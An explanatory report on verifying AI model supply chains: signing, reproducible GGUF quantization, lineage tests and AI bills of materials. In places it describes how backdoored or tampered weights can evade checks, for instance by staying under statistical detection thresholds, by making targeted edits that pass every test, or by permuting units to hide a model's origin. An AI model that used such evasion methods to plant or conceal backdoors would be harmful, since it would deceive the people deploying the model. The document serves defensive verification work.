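NVIDIA documents verification thoroughly, but the procedure is cumbersome. Its serving software, NIM, automatically compares downloaded files with a list of known checksums, but users have to check the publisher's signature manually. *Model Signature Verification* tells them to look up a 64-character profile number, find the matching version label inside the software package, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run the check. This verifies a second copy of the model. Unless the user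 then makes NIM load that copy, the files in use have passed only the checksum test.

The position is similar in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on server clusters. In July 2026, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) described signature checks on models that KServe downloads as still manual. Red Hat ships an add-on that checks files already in place, but only for workloads that an administrator has marked. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe verify models itself and refuse to start one if the check fails for any reason. A missing signature would count as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. The proposal also includes a warning-only mode, which he regards as a temporary aid for companies switching over and not as protection.

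Signatures have some value even when few users verify them, because one researcher who finds a mismatch on a popular download can warn everyone else. This does not help a victim who receives an altered copy that nobody else sees. Only software that checks the signature every time protects that victim.

### Signed models are not necessarily safe

People may take a signature as a sign of quality, and some material promoting signing encourages this. Red Hat lists dataset poisoning among the attacks that signing helps to prevent, but signing helps only against changes made after the publisher signs the dataset. NVIDIA puts a "Signed" badge on its model pages, which a hurried buyer could easily mistake for a safety rating.

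The people who run the signing infrastructure are more careful about what a signature proves. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that a signature shows who controlled an account at a certain time. Users must still decide whether to trust that person and whether the software is any good. A badge reading "Files signed by IBM" would make this clearer than "Signed" or "Verified", and would also help users spot look-alike accounts because it names the signer.

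### CoSAI's three stages

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity, which organizations can adopt in stages. At the most basic level, a publisher signs the model as a sealed package, and users check who signed it and whether the files have changed. All four cases above assume this level.

At the next level, signatures refer to one another. If the hospital fine-tunes Granite, it signs its own version and links it to IBM's signed original, so a clinic that receives the fine-tuned model can see which model it came from and who changed it. At the most advanced level, publishers sign structured statements about how they trained and tested the model, and the user's software automatically checks those statements against rules. For example, a bank could block any model that lacks a signed statement that it reached a certain benchmark score.

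The OMS format mainly serves the basic level for now. Signed records of origin are planned for later releases. The more advanced levels also require cooperation along the whole chain. If IBM signed only its model files, the hospital could not supply a signed account of how IBM trained the model, however good the hospital's own records were.

Signing a statement does not make it true. CoSAI responds that users who catch a publisher in a false claim can stop trusting that identity. This gives IBM a strong reason to be honest, since it has a reputation to protect. It only weakly deters someone who opens a new account for each upload, or anyone confident that nobody will find a backdoor they planted.

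### Revoking a signature after a compromise

Suppose IBM learns that an intruder signed a backdoored model in its name a month ago. If IBM signs with a long-lived key, it can revoke that key and tell users to reject anything signed with it. But users would also reject the legitimate models signed with that key, unless they had reliable evidence of when IBM signed each one. IBM would have to sign those models again with a new key and get that key to every user.

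Sigstore has no long-lived key to revoke. Its designers meant to avoid the need for revocation by letting certificates expire within minutes. However, the signature on the backdoored model remains valid, because the verifier checks only whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Nobody can delete the log entry either, even if it is illegitimate, according to the description of a talk at the cloud-computing conference KubeCon (2025). IBM can recover its account, but it also has to publish the hashes of the bad files so that users can block them. Sigstore suggests such a blocklist for small organizations. A blocklist works only if the verifying software regularly fetches an up-to-date copy, which a server without internet access cannot do.

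Sigstore has a stronger system for its own keys, though that system doesn't cover a stolen account at IBM. Several people in different organizations hold Sigstore's root keys offline, and a majority of them can replace a compromised service key. They can also record when the compromise happened, so that earlier signatures stay valid.

IBM also has to discover the false signature before it can respond. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* lists Purdue University as running a monitor of the log, but that monitor checks only whether anyone has removed or rewritten entries, so it would not detect a release that IBM never intended. IBM has to watch the log for entries under its own identity, and Sigstore provides a free tool for this.

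An attacker can also exploit a valid signature without stealing anything. If IBM repairs a faulty model and signs the new version, someone who controls the download server can keep supplying the old one, and it will still pass verification. Kliukovkin recommends that users specify the exact hash they expect, or at least require the signed manifest to name the right model and version. Neither measure reveals whether a newer version exists, and he leaves that problem open.

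### Developers who do not want to be named

Keyless signing records the signer's account, often an email address, in a permanent public log, which is a serious drawback for people who publish under a pseudonym. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) reports that proposals to add Sigstore to RubyGems and Crates.io, the package repositories for the Ruby and Rust programming languages, stalled partly for this reason. A rule that accepted only Sigstore signatures tied to personal accounts could drive away some of the volunteers who quantize and fine-tune models.

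Companies can sign with a shared email address, as IBM does. A volunteer can sign with an ordinary key, which requires no name or log entry. Users then cannot learn who the volunteer is, but they can check that the same key signed an earlier, well-regarded release, which is enough for many purposes. A hub that issued its own login tokens, as OpenSSF recommends, might let uploaders sign under their account names.

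Merrill and colleagues designed Speranza to keep Sigstore's convenience without publishing developers' names. The repository and the certificate authority each publish a sealed value that conceals the developer's identity. The developer then proves mathematically that both values contain the same identity. This adds less than a millisecond of computation to signing and verifying.

Speranza hides the developer's name from the public, but the certificate authority and the repository still know it, so a court order or an intruder at either organization could expose it. The developer can also no longer search the log for misuse of their identity. This weakens security somewhat, because that search is the main way to discover a stolen account.

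### Dependence on a few login providers

Sigstore accepts a valid token from a trusted login provider as proof of identity. An intruder at Google or GitHub could therefore sign as any developer who uses that provider, and someone who steals a single account could sign as its owner. Sigstore advises developers to protect their accounts with a second login step, but it cannot check whether they do. If a provider suspends an account, its owner can no longer sign new models under that identity, though the old signatures remain valid.

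Large organizations can avoid this dependence by running their own login provider, as IBM does, or their own copy of Sigstore, but they then become responsible for its security. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes that several independent services confirm a signer's identity, so that an intruder would have to deceive more than one of them. In its designers' tests, a prototype built on Sigstore added little overhead. The OMS format also accepts ordinary keys and certificates, so a government or hub could require signed releases without making every developer depend on these companies.

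### What signing costs

Hashing a model adds little time if the software is well designed. Kliukovkin measured the time to download and hash 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, on a test machine with a fairly slow disk. A company that checks a stored model before every use has no download during which to do the hashing. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moved the hashing to the graphics processor that runs the model. Hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, and *Sentry*'s method was up to 269 times faster than the paper's baseline.

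For a large laboratory, most of the work of signing releases is organizational. It has to decide who may approve a signature, protect the machine that signs, publish the identity that users should expect, monitor the log and prepare for a compromise. Signing does not replace these precautions. PyPI's *security model*, from the main repository for Python packages, warns that developers must still limit who can start the publishing process. NVIDIA says it added signing to its publishing process seamlessly, but it helped write the standard and gives no figures for staff time. A laboratory that signs its software already has most of these arrangements.

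A lone developer can use Sigstore's public service for free. Once the tool is installed, signing takes one command and a browser login. However, the developer has to sign again after every change. The manifest covers every file the signer has not excluded, so correcting a typo in the model card can break verification. Practitioners interviewed for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) valued Sigstore but still had trouble using it.

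Starting may be the hardest part of signing releases. In the registries where signing was voluntary, Schorlemmer and colleagues found that a release was about 40 times as likely to be signed if the project had signed before. Part of this difference must come from some developers being more inclined to sign than others. If the initial effort is also a barrier, a hub could remove much of it by signing models at upload, as Kaggle's prototype did.

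## Verifying quantized and fine-tuned copies

A hospital that checks IBM's signature on a Granite model may still end up running a volunteer's 4-bit copy, which that signature does not cover. Even if the volunteer signs the copy, the hospital has to trust the volunteer's claim that it contains only rounded versions of IBM's weights.

When a volunteer converts a model, someone else can check for covert changes by repeating the conversion from the original weights. If the result matches the volunteer's file bit for bit, the volunteer changed nothing else. This check, called re-derivation, doesn't require trusting the volunteer, but the person doing it must know exactly how the volunteer made the file.

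### The 200 most popular GGUF repositories

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offer models in GGUF, the single-file format that most converters use. Two contained no model weights. From each of the other 198, which came from 61 publishers, they picked one typical file and looked for four things that a verifier needs:

- the full-precision weights that the converter started from
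- the conversion program and its version
- the calibration file, if the converter used one, which records how strongly different weights affect the model's processing of some sample text, so that the program can round the important ones more carefully
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build the conversion program

None of the 198 repositories recorded all four. The original weights and any calibration file were publicly available for 148 of them. Nineteen model cards named the version of llama.cpp, the open-source program that usually does the conversion. But no file or card recorded the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings, and GGUF has no field for them.

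If the record of how a file was made is missing, a verifier may still be able to reproduce the file by guessing the settings and checking whether the result matches. Liu and Tsai tried this on a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy of each of four Qwen models, all from one volunteer who discloses more than most. They reproduced one of the eight files using only what the model cards disclosed, and seven of the eight after supplying two missing settings.

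One missing setting was the exact mix of precisions. A label such as "4-bit" describes most of a file, but a converter may store some tensors (tables of weights) more precisely than others. The volunteer didn't use the program's standard mix, but a verifier can read the mix used from the finished file. The volunteer had published 23 quantized versions of one of these models. Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of them from the label alone, but they reproduced all 23 once they copied the mix.

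The other setting affects rounding. Some builds of llama.cpp multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round after each step. The program tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the best. When two scales are almost equally good, the tiny difference in rounding can change which one the program keeps, and therefore the numbers stored in the block.

A compiler option makes the program round after every step. With this option, two different types of processor produced identical files in all four formats that Liu and Tsai compared. They measured the option's effect on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for only one model and format. Perplexity rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, the option was not on by default in llama.cpp.

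The eighth file came from an older version of llama.cpp whose calculations also depend on the machine used to build it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best reproduced 170 of the file's 339 tensors. Many older files may therefore remain unverifiable even if every converter keeps records from now on.

Liu and Tsai also reproduced all 363 tensors of a volunteer's 4-bit copy of IBM's Granite 4.2 3B. This would only partly reassure the hospital, because the check started from the volunteer's own full-precision GGUF file rather than from IBM's. A volunteer who tampered with that file would pass. Someone also has to repeat the earlier step that produced it, which Liu and Tsai did successfully for the one repository they tried, a copy of a Qwen model.

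The calibration file is harder to check. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text and found that none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The differences were tiny, but using the recomputed file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Converters therefore have to publish the calibration file itself, with its hash. Even then, re-deriving the quantized copy shows only that the converter used that file, not that the file is harmless.

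Re-derivation also cannot find a problem in the original. *Mind the Gap* shows that an original can look benign while an honestly made quantized copy misbehaves, so testers should examine the copies that people run.

### Why statistical comparison is not enough

A verifier who does not know the build environment may produce a file that differs from an honest converter's. The verifier could then check whether the differences look like rounding or tampering. In a 4-bit copy of a model with 1.5 billion weights, changing only the rounding setting altered 0.22% of the weights, mostly by very little. When Liu and Tsai tampered with weights at random, each affected weight moved about 20 times as far.

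Statistical tests based on this contrast reliably caught random tampering once it affected about 0.2% of the weights. An attacker who stayed below that level could hide changes to roughly two million of the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights. A verifier who has to allow for more build environments must tolerate larger differences between legitimate copies, which gives an attacker more room to hide changes.

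Targeted tampering can succeed with far fewer changes. In one demonstration, a few small edits made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the altered file passed every statistical test. The effect was modest, and the edits worked on two of the three prompts tried. If the conversion is exactly reproducible, comparing hashes would reveal any of these edits.

### Checking only part of a file

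When a conversion is reproducible, a verifier might save work by re-deriving only a random sample of the file. Suppose an attacker has altered 1% of a file's million blocks of weights. One random check has a 0.99 probability of missing the tampering. The probability that 300 checks all miss it is about 0.99 to the power of 300, or 0.049, so 300 checks give about a 95% chance of detection.

Checking a random sample of the file works well only when the tampering is widespread. If the attacker altered just one of the file's million units, the chance of finding it would equal the share of units the verifier checks, so a 95% chance would require checking 950,000 of them.

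| Altered units in a file of one million | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million such blocks. Liu and Tsai calculate that finding 100 altered blocks among them would take roughly 800,000 checks. Each check also requires the matching original weights. If the developer has published only one hash for the whole file, the verifier must download all 14 gigabytes to confirm those weights. After downloading the file, the verifier might as well re-derive the entire copy, which llama.cpp can do on an ordinary processor.

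Sampling is suited to catching careless or wholesale changes, such as converting the wrong model, but it offers little protection against someone who deliberately edits a few weights.

### What Debian's experience suggests

The developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, have worked on the same problem for over a decade. Debian's source code is public, but most people install packages that someone else has compiled. In *reproduce.debian.net*, Levsen (2026) calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate identical files, bit for bit. In May 2026, a rebuilding service reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in Debian's next release.

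Reaching this level required fixing 4,347 bugs. Levsen lists timestamps and the names of build folders as the most common causes of differences. Developers can often remove or standardize these details without affecting how a program works. Differences caused by quantization are harder to remove because they are in the weights themselves. But Debian also records each package's build environment in a separate file, and converters could do the same.

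In May 2026, Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian would keep new packages out of its next release if nobody could reproduce them. The rule also covers existing packages that are no longer reproducible. In a follow-up message, Gevers invited developers to request exceptions. He also distinguished stress tests, which deliberately vary the build environment, from attempts to rebuild a package in its recorded environment. The stress tests are harder to pass, but users mainly need to know whether anyone can reproduce the files they run. By that standard, a GGUF file with a complete build record would be good enough even if other environments produced a different file.

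GGUF files should be easier to make reproducible than Debian packages in one respect. Debian had to persuade the developers of thousands of programs to make changes, whereas llama.cpp and tools built on the same code produce most GGUF files. A change to that code would reach most converters with their next update. Levsen calls full reproducibility "a political decision and nothing technical". That seems about right for new GGUF files, but it is a little strong for quantization as a whole, because nobody has managed to reproduce some older files.

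### Inferring where a fine-tuned or merged model came from

Re-derivation rarely works for fine-tuned models because the verifier would need the training data. An insurance company, for example, is unlikely to publish the letters it used. Merged models, which combine the weights of several parents, are easier to re-derive if their authors publish the recipe, but many do not. When a verifier can't re-derive a file to compare, it can still try to determine whether one model descends from another.

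A fine-tuned copy can often be matched to its original because fine-tuning tends to change weights only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared Meta's Llama 2 with a fine-tuned version of it. The pair scored 0.9998 on a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights are proportional to each other. A quantized copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

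The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. It samples the same positions in every model of a given shape and compares four properties, including the weights and how widely they vary from layer to layer. In a test on 13 models with documented origins, it identified the right parent every time. It reported no matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but with so few pairs, the true rate of false matches could still be around 3%.

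The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods take something close to a weighted average of the parents, so the same average should hold at the sampled positions, and the tool solves for the proportions that fit best. For a model with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, the user has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the tool assigned 44% to a grandparent, though it did not classify the model as a merge.

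Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its internal units without changing its answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tested this on fine-tuned models from four families, and a direct comparison of weights lost over 93% of its signal. The paper's method was unaffected because it multiplies together matrices whose rearrangements cancel out. It gave two close descendants of Llama 2 scores above 0.99 and seven independent models at most 0.0004. Code Llama, which Meta trained much further on programming code, scored only 0.336. That score is still easy to distinguish from zero, but it shows that extensive further training weakens the evidence.

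Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, can make a copy even harder to verify. Both *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) and *AttnDiff* (2026) found that older methods of comparing weights failed after heavy pruning. *AttnDiff* instead compares patterns in how models direct attention across a text, and its scores for pruned models stayed above 0.98.

Some methods instead produce false positives. *FNF* (2026) found that one popular measure, which compares models' internal activations, gave high similarity scores to clearly unrelated models. An investigator who relied on it could wrongly accuse a developer of copying.

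Changing a model's number of layers also defeats many methods. The tool from Bin Adil and Aamir reported no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's answers, because the new model inherits no weights.

When a model is available only through a hosted service, an investigator has to compare its answers with those of the suspected original. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested this method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. It found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it identified as derived were correctly identified. This is useful for deciding which models to investigate, but a regulator could not reasonably impose a penalty when up to one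 accusation in ten is wrong.

A dispute in July 2025 showed how hard it can be to judge evidence that one model was derived from another. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued over the number for days until someone compared it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models. The group's analysis then disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it. A court or regulator would need a public method, the scores of unrelated models for comparison, and a copy of the disputed files.

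### Why descent does not show that a model is safe

If a lineage test confirms that a fine-tuned model descends from Granite, that rules out some kinds of fraud, such as putting IBM's name on an unrelated model. But the hospital still wouldn't know from the test what the fine-tuning changed. Casper and colleagues describe thousands of open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and all of these are genuine descendants of their originals.

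A good lineage test is designed to ignore later changes to a model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model's family by the internal pattern associated with refusing requests. The method still recognized two models after someone had broken their safeguards, although the signal was weaker. A weaker signal might serve as a warning, but a backdoor that leaves ordinary refusals alone would probably not produce one.

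Bin Adil and Aamir found that quantizing a model below about five bits per weight changes it about as much as light fine-tuning does. Their tool can identify the parent of a 4-bit copy but cannot tell whether someone has also lightly fine-tuned the copy. A dishonest converter could exploit this, so a lineage test is no substitute for re-deriving the copy from its parent where that is possible.

Lineage tests are more useful where lineage records are missing, because they can point testers to a suspect model's likely original or to undeclared descendants of a backdoored model. The tests do not always show which model came first. For example, Thakur and Khoury's score is the same whichever of the two models is the original, and they warn that it does not prove ownership or wrongdoing.

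### Recording the build settings

The easiest option is to change the file format. Liu and Tsai recommend that GGUF files record the version of the conversion program and its build settings, and that llama.cpp adopt the reproducible rounding option. They also want anyone who converts a model to sign a list of everything they used, including the hashes of the original weights and the calibration file. Others could then check the list and hold the signer responsible for any false entry.

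Volunteers would have little extra work if llama.cpp filled in the fields automatically. Publishing the inputs is a bigger demand. In the sample of 198 repositories, 87 did not include a full-precision GGUF file, which takes up several times as much space as a 4-bit copy. Some volunteers may also see their calibration data as part of their craft. llama.cpp already lets them leave the calibration record out of a file, and a strict disclosure rule would remove that option for those who wanted their copies verified.

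### Official quantized releases

Developers could instead make and sign the quantized copies themselves. The hospital could then check IBM's signature on the file it runs, without relying on a volunteer or waiting for anyone to repeat the conversion.

An official label does not guarantee a working file, however. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Ollama, not the models' developers, converted the models into these files. Seven files were practically useless, solving at most 6 of 164 programming tasks. Patodiya repeated the conversion for five of them and reproduced every tensor, so the conversion itself had ruined those five, not corruption or tampering.

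Most of the failures came from skipping calibration. With calibration, three of the four failing versions of one Qwen model went from solving no tasks to solving between 76 and 113. A well-known volunteer's calibrated copies did about as well, as did two that Qwen released. Of 22 popular files from volunteers and other uploaders, 20 worked normally, and the other two worked once Patodiya supplied the right chat template.

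Patodiya could easily verify Ollama's uncalibrated files because doing so required no calibration file. The volunteer's files are better but harder to verify because they do require one. A policy that rewarded reproducibility alone could therefore push converters toward worse models. Patodiya recommends testing low-precision files before publication. A first test of 15 tasks takes about 30 seconds per file and caught all seven failures, though it covers only programming and does not look for backdoors.

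Developers are also unlikely to offer as many versions as volunteers do. Qwen released two of the four low-precision versions that failed in Ollama's library, while the volunteer whose files Liu and Tsai reproduced offered 23 versions of one small model. Official releases would probably draw users away from volunteers for popular models and common formats. If a government or hub accepted only official copies, people with unusual or older hardware would lose many of their options, and so would users of models whose developers never publish a quantized version.

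### Independent rebuilders

A third option lets anyone convert a model and has other organizations repeat the conversion. Liu and Tsai propose that these rebuilders publish signed results in a transparency log, where nobody can remove a report of a mismatch without being noticed. Users would look up the result instead of repeating the conversion themselves. If the conversion is exactly reproducible, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy.

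Debian already has five or six such rebuilding services, according to Levsen, who asks others to set up more so that users don't have to trust him. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer refuses any package unless a chosen number of rebuilders have confirmed it.

Anyone checking a file by rebuilding it has to do the conversion themselves, because finding the same file elsewhere is weak evidence that it is correct. Patodiya found one of Ollama's faulty files under three other names on Hugging Face. Anyone who compared those copies would have seen apparently independent sources agree exactly.

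Of the three options, repeating the conversion probably suits volunteers best. Because the evidence comes from the rebuild, a file from a pseudonymous volunteer or a newcomer could be as well supported as one from a famous converter. The volunteer would still have to disclose the inputs, and somebody would have to pay for the rebuilders' computers and storage. Rebuilding could start with the few accounts whose copies people download most.

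Rebuilders should question the converter about a mismatch before anyone publicly alleges tampering. A file that no one tampered with can fail to match because its record is incomplete or because two processors store the same value differently. On one type of processor, two of Liu and Tsai's eight files failed only because of how the program stored blocks of zeros. Exact reproduction may be impossible for formats that need a graphics processor. For those formats, Liu and Tsai suggest attestation as a fallback, in which secure hardware signs a statement of which program made the file and from which inputs.

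Debian's gradual approach would also reduce the harm to volunteers. Rebuilders could begin with new files whose records are complete and mark the ones they confirm. Older files and those with private calibration data would stay available without the mark, and a hospital could decide whether to accept them.

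## Provenance records and bills of materials

To repeat a conversion, a rebuilder needs to know which files the converter started from and what the converter did to them. A hospital choosing a fine-tuned model needs similar information, as does anyone looking for every copy of a model that turned out to have a backdoor. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, can provide this information if someone has filled in the list honestly. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of components that many companies already produce for ordinary programs.

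### A sample entry

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes one of IBM's Granite models to draft discharge letters and gives the fine-tuned model to a clinic. Its entry might contain the following information, though the actual file would be machine-readable.

| Field | Entry | How the clinic could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | discharge-letters | It can't, because anyone can reuse a name |
| Version | 1.2, March 2026 | Compare it with the hospital's list of releases |
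| Hash | 9f3c…, covering all the model's files | Hash the downloaded files |
| Supplier | The hospital | Check the hospital's signature |
| Original developer | IBM | Look up the parent's hash in IBM's signed releases |
| Parent model | Granite 4.0 Micro, hash 41be… | Compare the two models' weights |
| Datasets | 6,000 private discharge letters, hash c07a… | Ask an auditor who may see the letters |
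| License | Apache 2.0 | Read the parent's license |
| Declared unknowns | Unknown: the full contents of Granite's training data. Withheld: the letters | Ask IBM or the hospital |

An AIBOM differs from a model card, which mainly describes a model's behavior and purpose for human readers. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) treats the card as one source of information for the AIBOM. An AIBOM also differs from a signature, which does not record a file's origins. The hospital can combine the two by signing the AIBOM. The clinic can then use the model's hash in the AIBOM to check that the record belongs to the files it received.

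### The G7 and CISA lists

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together the member countries' cybersecurity agencies, published a list of "minimum elements" for AIBOMs. The list groups 50 elements (some writers count 48) into seven clusters. One cluster describes the AIBOM itself, including its author, date and signature. The others cover the system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. The document states that the elements are not mandatory and create no standard or legal requirement.

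The elements most relevant to tampering are the hash and producer of each model and the hash and provenance of each dataset. They have two weaknesses. The parent model has no element of its own and belongs in a general description, along with the model's capabilities and limitations, where software may have trouble finding it. The model hash may cover "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts", so an entry that hashes the weights but not the chat template would satisfy the list.

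The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies updated the list of minimum elements for ordinary software in July. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields, including new ones for each component's hash and license. It applies to AI systems because they are software, but it adds no fields for models or datasets.

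CISA's list does include a rule that would be useful for models. If a field is empty, the author should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld. A blank field for Granite's training data could mean either, since the hospital does not know exactly what the data contains, whereas IBM does and may choose not to publish it.

The CISA and G7 lists differ on who counts as the producer of a fine-tuned model. CISA wants one producer named per component, while the G7 group allows several, including the companies that did the initial training and the fine-tuning. Naming several is better for tracing a covert modification, provided the entry shows which party did what.

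### Formats and build records

The two dominant formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a nonprofit concerned with software security. Both can describe models and datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how volunteers extended SPDX for this purpose. The volunteers considered 103 possible fields, kept 36 and made only a few of those compulsory, because they wanted a list short enough that people would use it, even if it was incomplete.

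These formats describe what a model contains, while SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers how it was made and how hard the record of that process is to forge. Google developed SLSA from its internal controls and gave it to OpenSSF, the group behind the model-signing standard. For a model, the training run takes the place of the software build.

| SLSA build level | Requirement | What it would mean for the hospital |
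|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists | An engineer writes down the parent, data and training program, perhaps wrongly |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | A cloud training service signs it, so later edits are detectable |
| 3 | The service also isolates each build and protects its signing key | An engineer who controls the training job cannot forge the record |

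*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's efforts to apply SLSA to models. According to the paper, a record is useful for protection only if tampering with it would be evident, and the higher SLSA levels are especially hard to reach for models. A training run is long and expensive, may span several systems, and is hard to isolate. Engineers often add data or code during the run, which a record made at the start would miss. Even a perfect level 3 record would list a poisoned dataset without showing that it was poisoned.

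### What Hugging Face models document today

Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool to generate AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) for all 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool collects whatever the uploader has published and scores the result for completeness. The average score was 54 out of 100. Fields that identify the AIBOM itself were always present, because the tool fills them in, but fields normally found in a model card were only 20% complete on average. About 39% of the AIBOMs named a dataset, and the field for training information was empty in all of them.

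A buyer should not rely on such a score. Scores ranged only from 46.6 for the worst-documented model to 68.7 for the best. Many of the 269 models that shared the top score were GGUF files, and Liu and Tsai found no GGUF repository with all the information needed to repeat the conversion. The tool can also count a field as complete when it contains only a placeholder. Because the tool gathers the uploader's own statements, an AIBOM generated this way is no more reliable than the web page it came from.

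Lineage is also poorly documented. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6% of 1.9 million Hugging Face models had a declared parent model and 7.1% had declared training datasets. Some of the others have no parent, but Hugging Face doesn't require or verify the declaration. Where a parent is listed, the record may still omit how the model was derived from it, for example by fine-tuning or quantization. The derivation method was missing for 52.7% of the language models examined in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). Someone looking for tampering needs this information to know whether it is worth trying to re-derive the model from its parent.

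### Agreeing on the fields before requiring them

In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a plan for moving from these patchy records to a common requirement. Its lead author, Allan Friedman, previously ran the US government's work on software bills of materials. Friedman and Leiserson argue that governments have general goals and engineers have workable formats, but nobody has settled which facts every AIBOM must contain.

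Friedman and Leiserson do not think the G7 list can serve as a minimum standard, because nobody has to follow it. Some of its elements, such as "security controls", are so open-ended that two companies could fill them in with entirely different kinds of information. The working group also drew up the list without the broad public participation that helped software bills of materials gain acceptance. They suggest starting with a smaller set and adding other fields once people agree on how to define them.

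| | Usable now | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Name, version, identifiers, hash, license, supplier, original developer, parent models, links to documentation | Role in the system, intended uses, security controls |
| Datasets | Name, version or date, location, hash, sensitivity, license, supplier, creator, links to documentation | Original sources, parent datasets, country of origin, processing history |

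This division seems realistic, but it makes tampering harder to detect. The fields that could help most in finding poisoned data, which record its original sources and how people filtered it, are among those that are not ready. The first AIBOMs would therefore be more useful for tracing altered models than poisoned datasets.

Requiring AIBOMs before agreeing on their contents could split the market. Suppose a health ministry asks for 20 fields, a defense ministry asks for 35 partly different ones and a bank sends its own questionnaire. A vendor would have to prepare the same facts three times, and a customer with three vendors would have to read three kinds of file. Friedman and Leiserson expect that vendors would then fight the requirements altogether. Without any requirement, however, companies have little reason to finish a standard or use it.

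The plan is to require inventories and develop a standard for them at the same time. Government contracts could immediately require vendors to keep an internal inventory of their models, datasets and software, in any format. The inventory would have to let the vendor quickly determine whether a newly discovered problem affects its product. Meanwhile, a working group of developers, customers, researchers and agencies would choose the minimum fields an inventory must contain. The plan includes model legislation that gives officials 540 days to finalize the list of fields and another 180 days to make it a condition of new contracts, or almost two years.

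In the first stage, customers have to take vendors at their word because they do not see the inventory. Friedman and Leiserson note that a vendor who lies to the government or a customer can face penalties for false claims or breach of contract. That threat should deter an established company reasonably well, but it doesn't apply to a volunteer who uploads a quantized model for free. Vendors who need to complete their own inventories would still have a reason to prefer volunteers who document their work.

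### Four difficult records

A dishonest converter can sign a record that declares a file to be a plain 4-bit copy of Granite and omits the backdoor, and the signature will still be valid. CISA therefore treats the accuracy of an SBOM separately from its signature. People have already made false or misleading claims about models. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Llama3-V, which others showed in June 2024 to be largely copied from a different model, and Reflection-70B, which its promoters presented that September as a breakthrough fine-tune until people compared its weights with those of other models.

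Investigators can use the weight comparisons and rebuilds described earlier to show that a declared parent or conversion is false. But if an uploader declares nothing, there is no claim to test, and the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir rightly does not treat a missing parent as a contradiction. A platform that penalizes false entries but accepts blank ones therefore gives dishonest uploaders a reason to leave the field blank. Requiring uploaders to enter a parent, "none" or "unknown" would remove that option.

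Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial developers keep their training data and their models' lineage secret, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. They would keep the fields for it and have suppliers mark the gaps. A hospital could then, for instance, accept a parent model with undisclosed training data for drafting letters but not for recommending drug doses. However, the hospital couldn't tell from a field marked "withheld" whether the developer was protecting a commercial advantage or hiding poisoned data.

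A dataset hash would help here because it doesn't reveal the data. An auditor who later gets access to the data can use the hash to check whether it is the same dataset the developer originally declared. Chaudhuri and colleagues discuss a more detailed version that encodes every training example, so that someone can later check whether a particular one was included. If 250 poisoned web pages were discovered, developers with such records could quickly find out which of their models had trained on those pages. Google had not decided how much detail to record. Friedman and Leiserson warn that even a single hash can be difficult for very large or changing collections.

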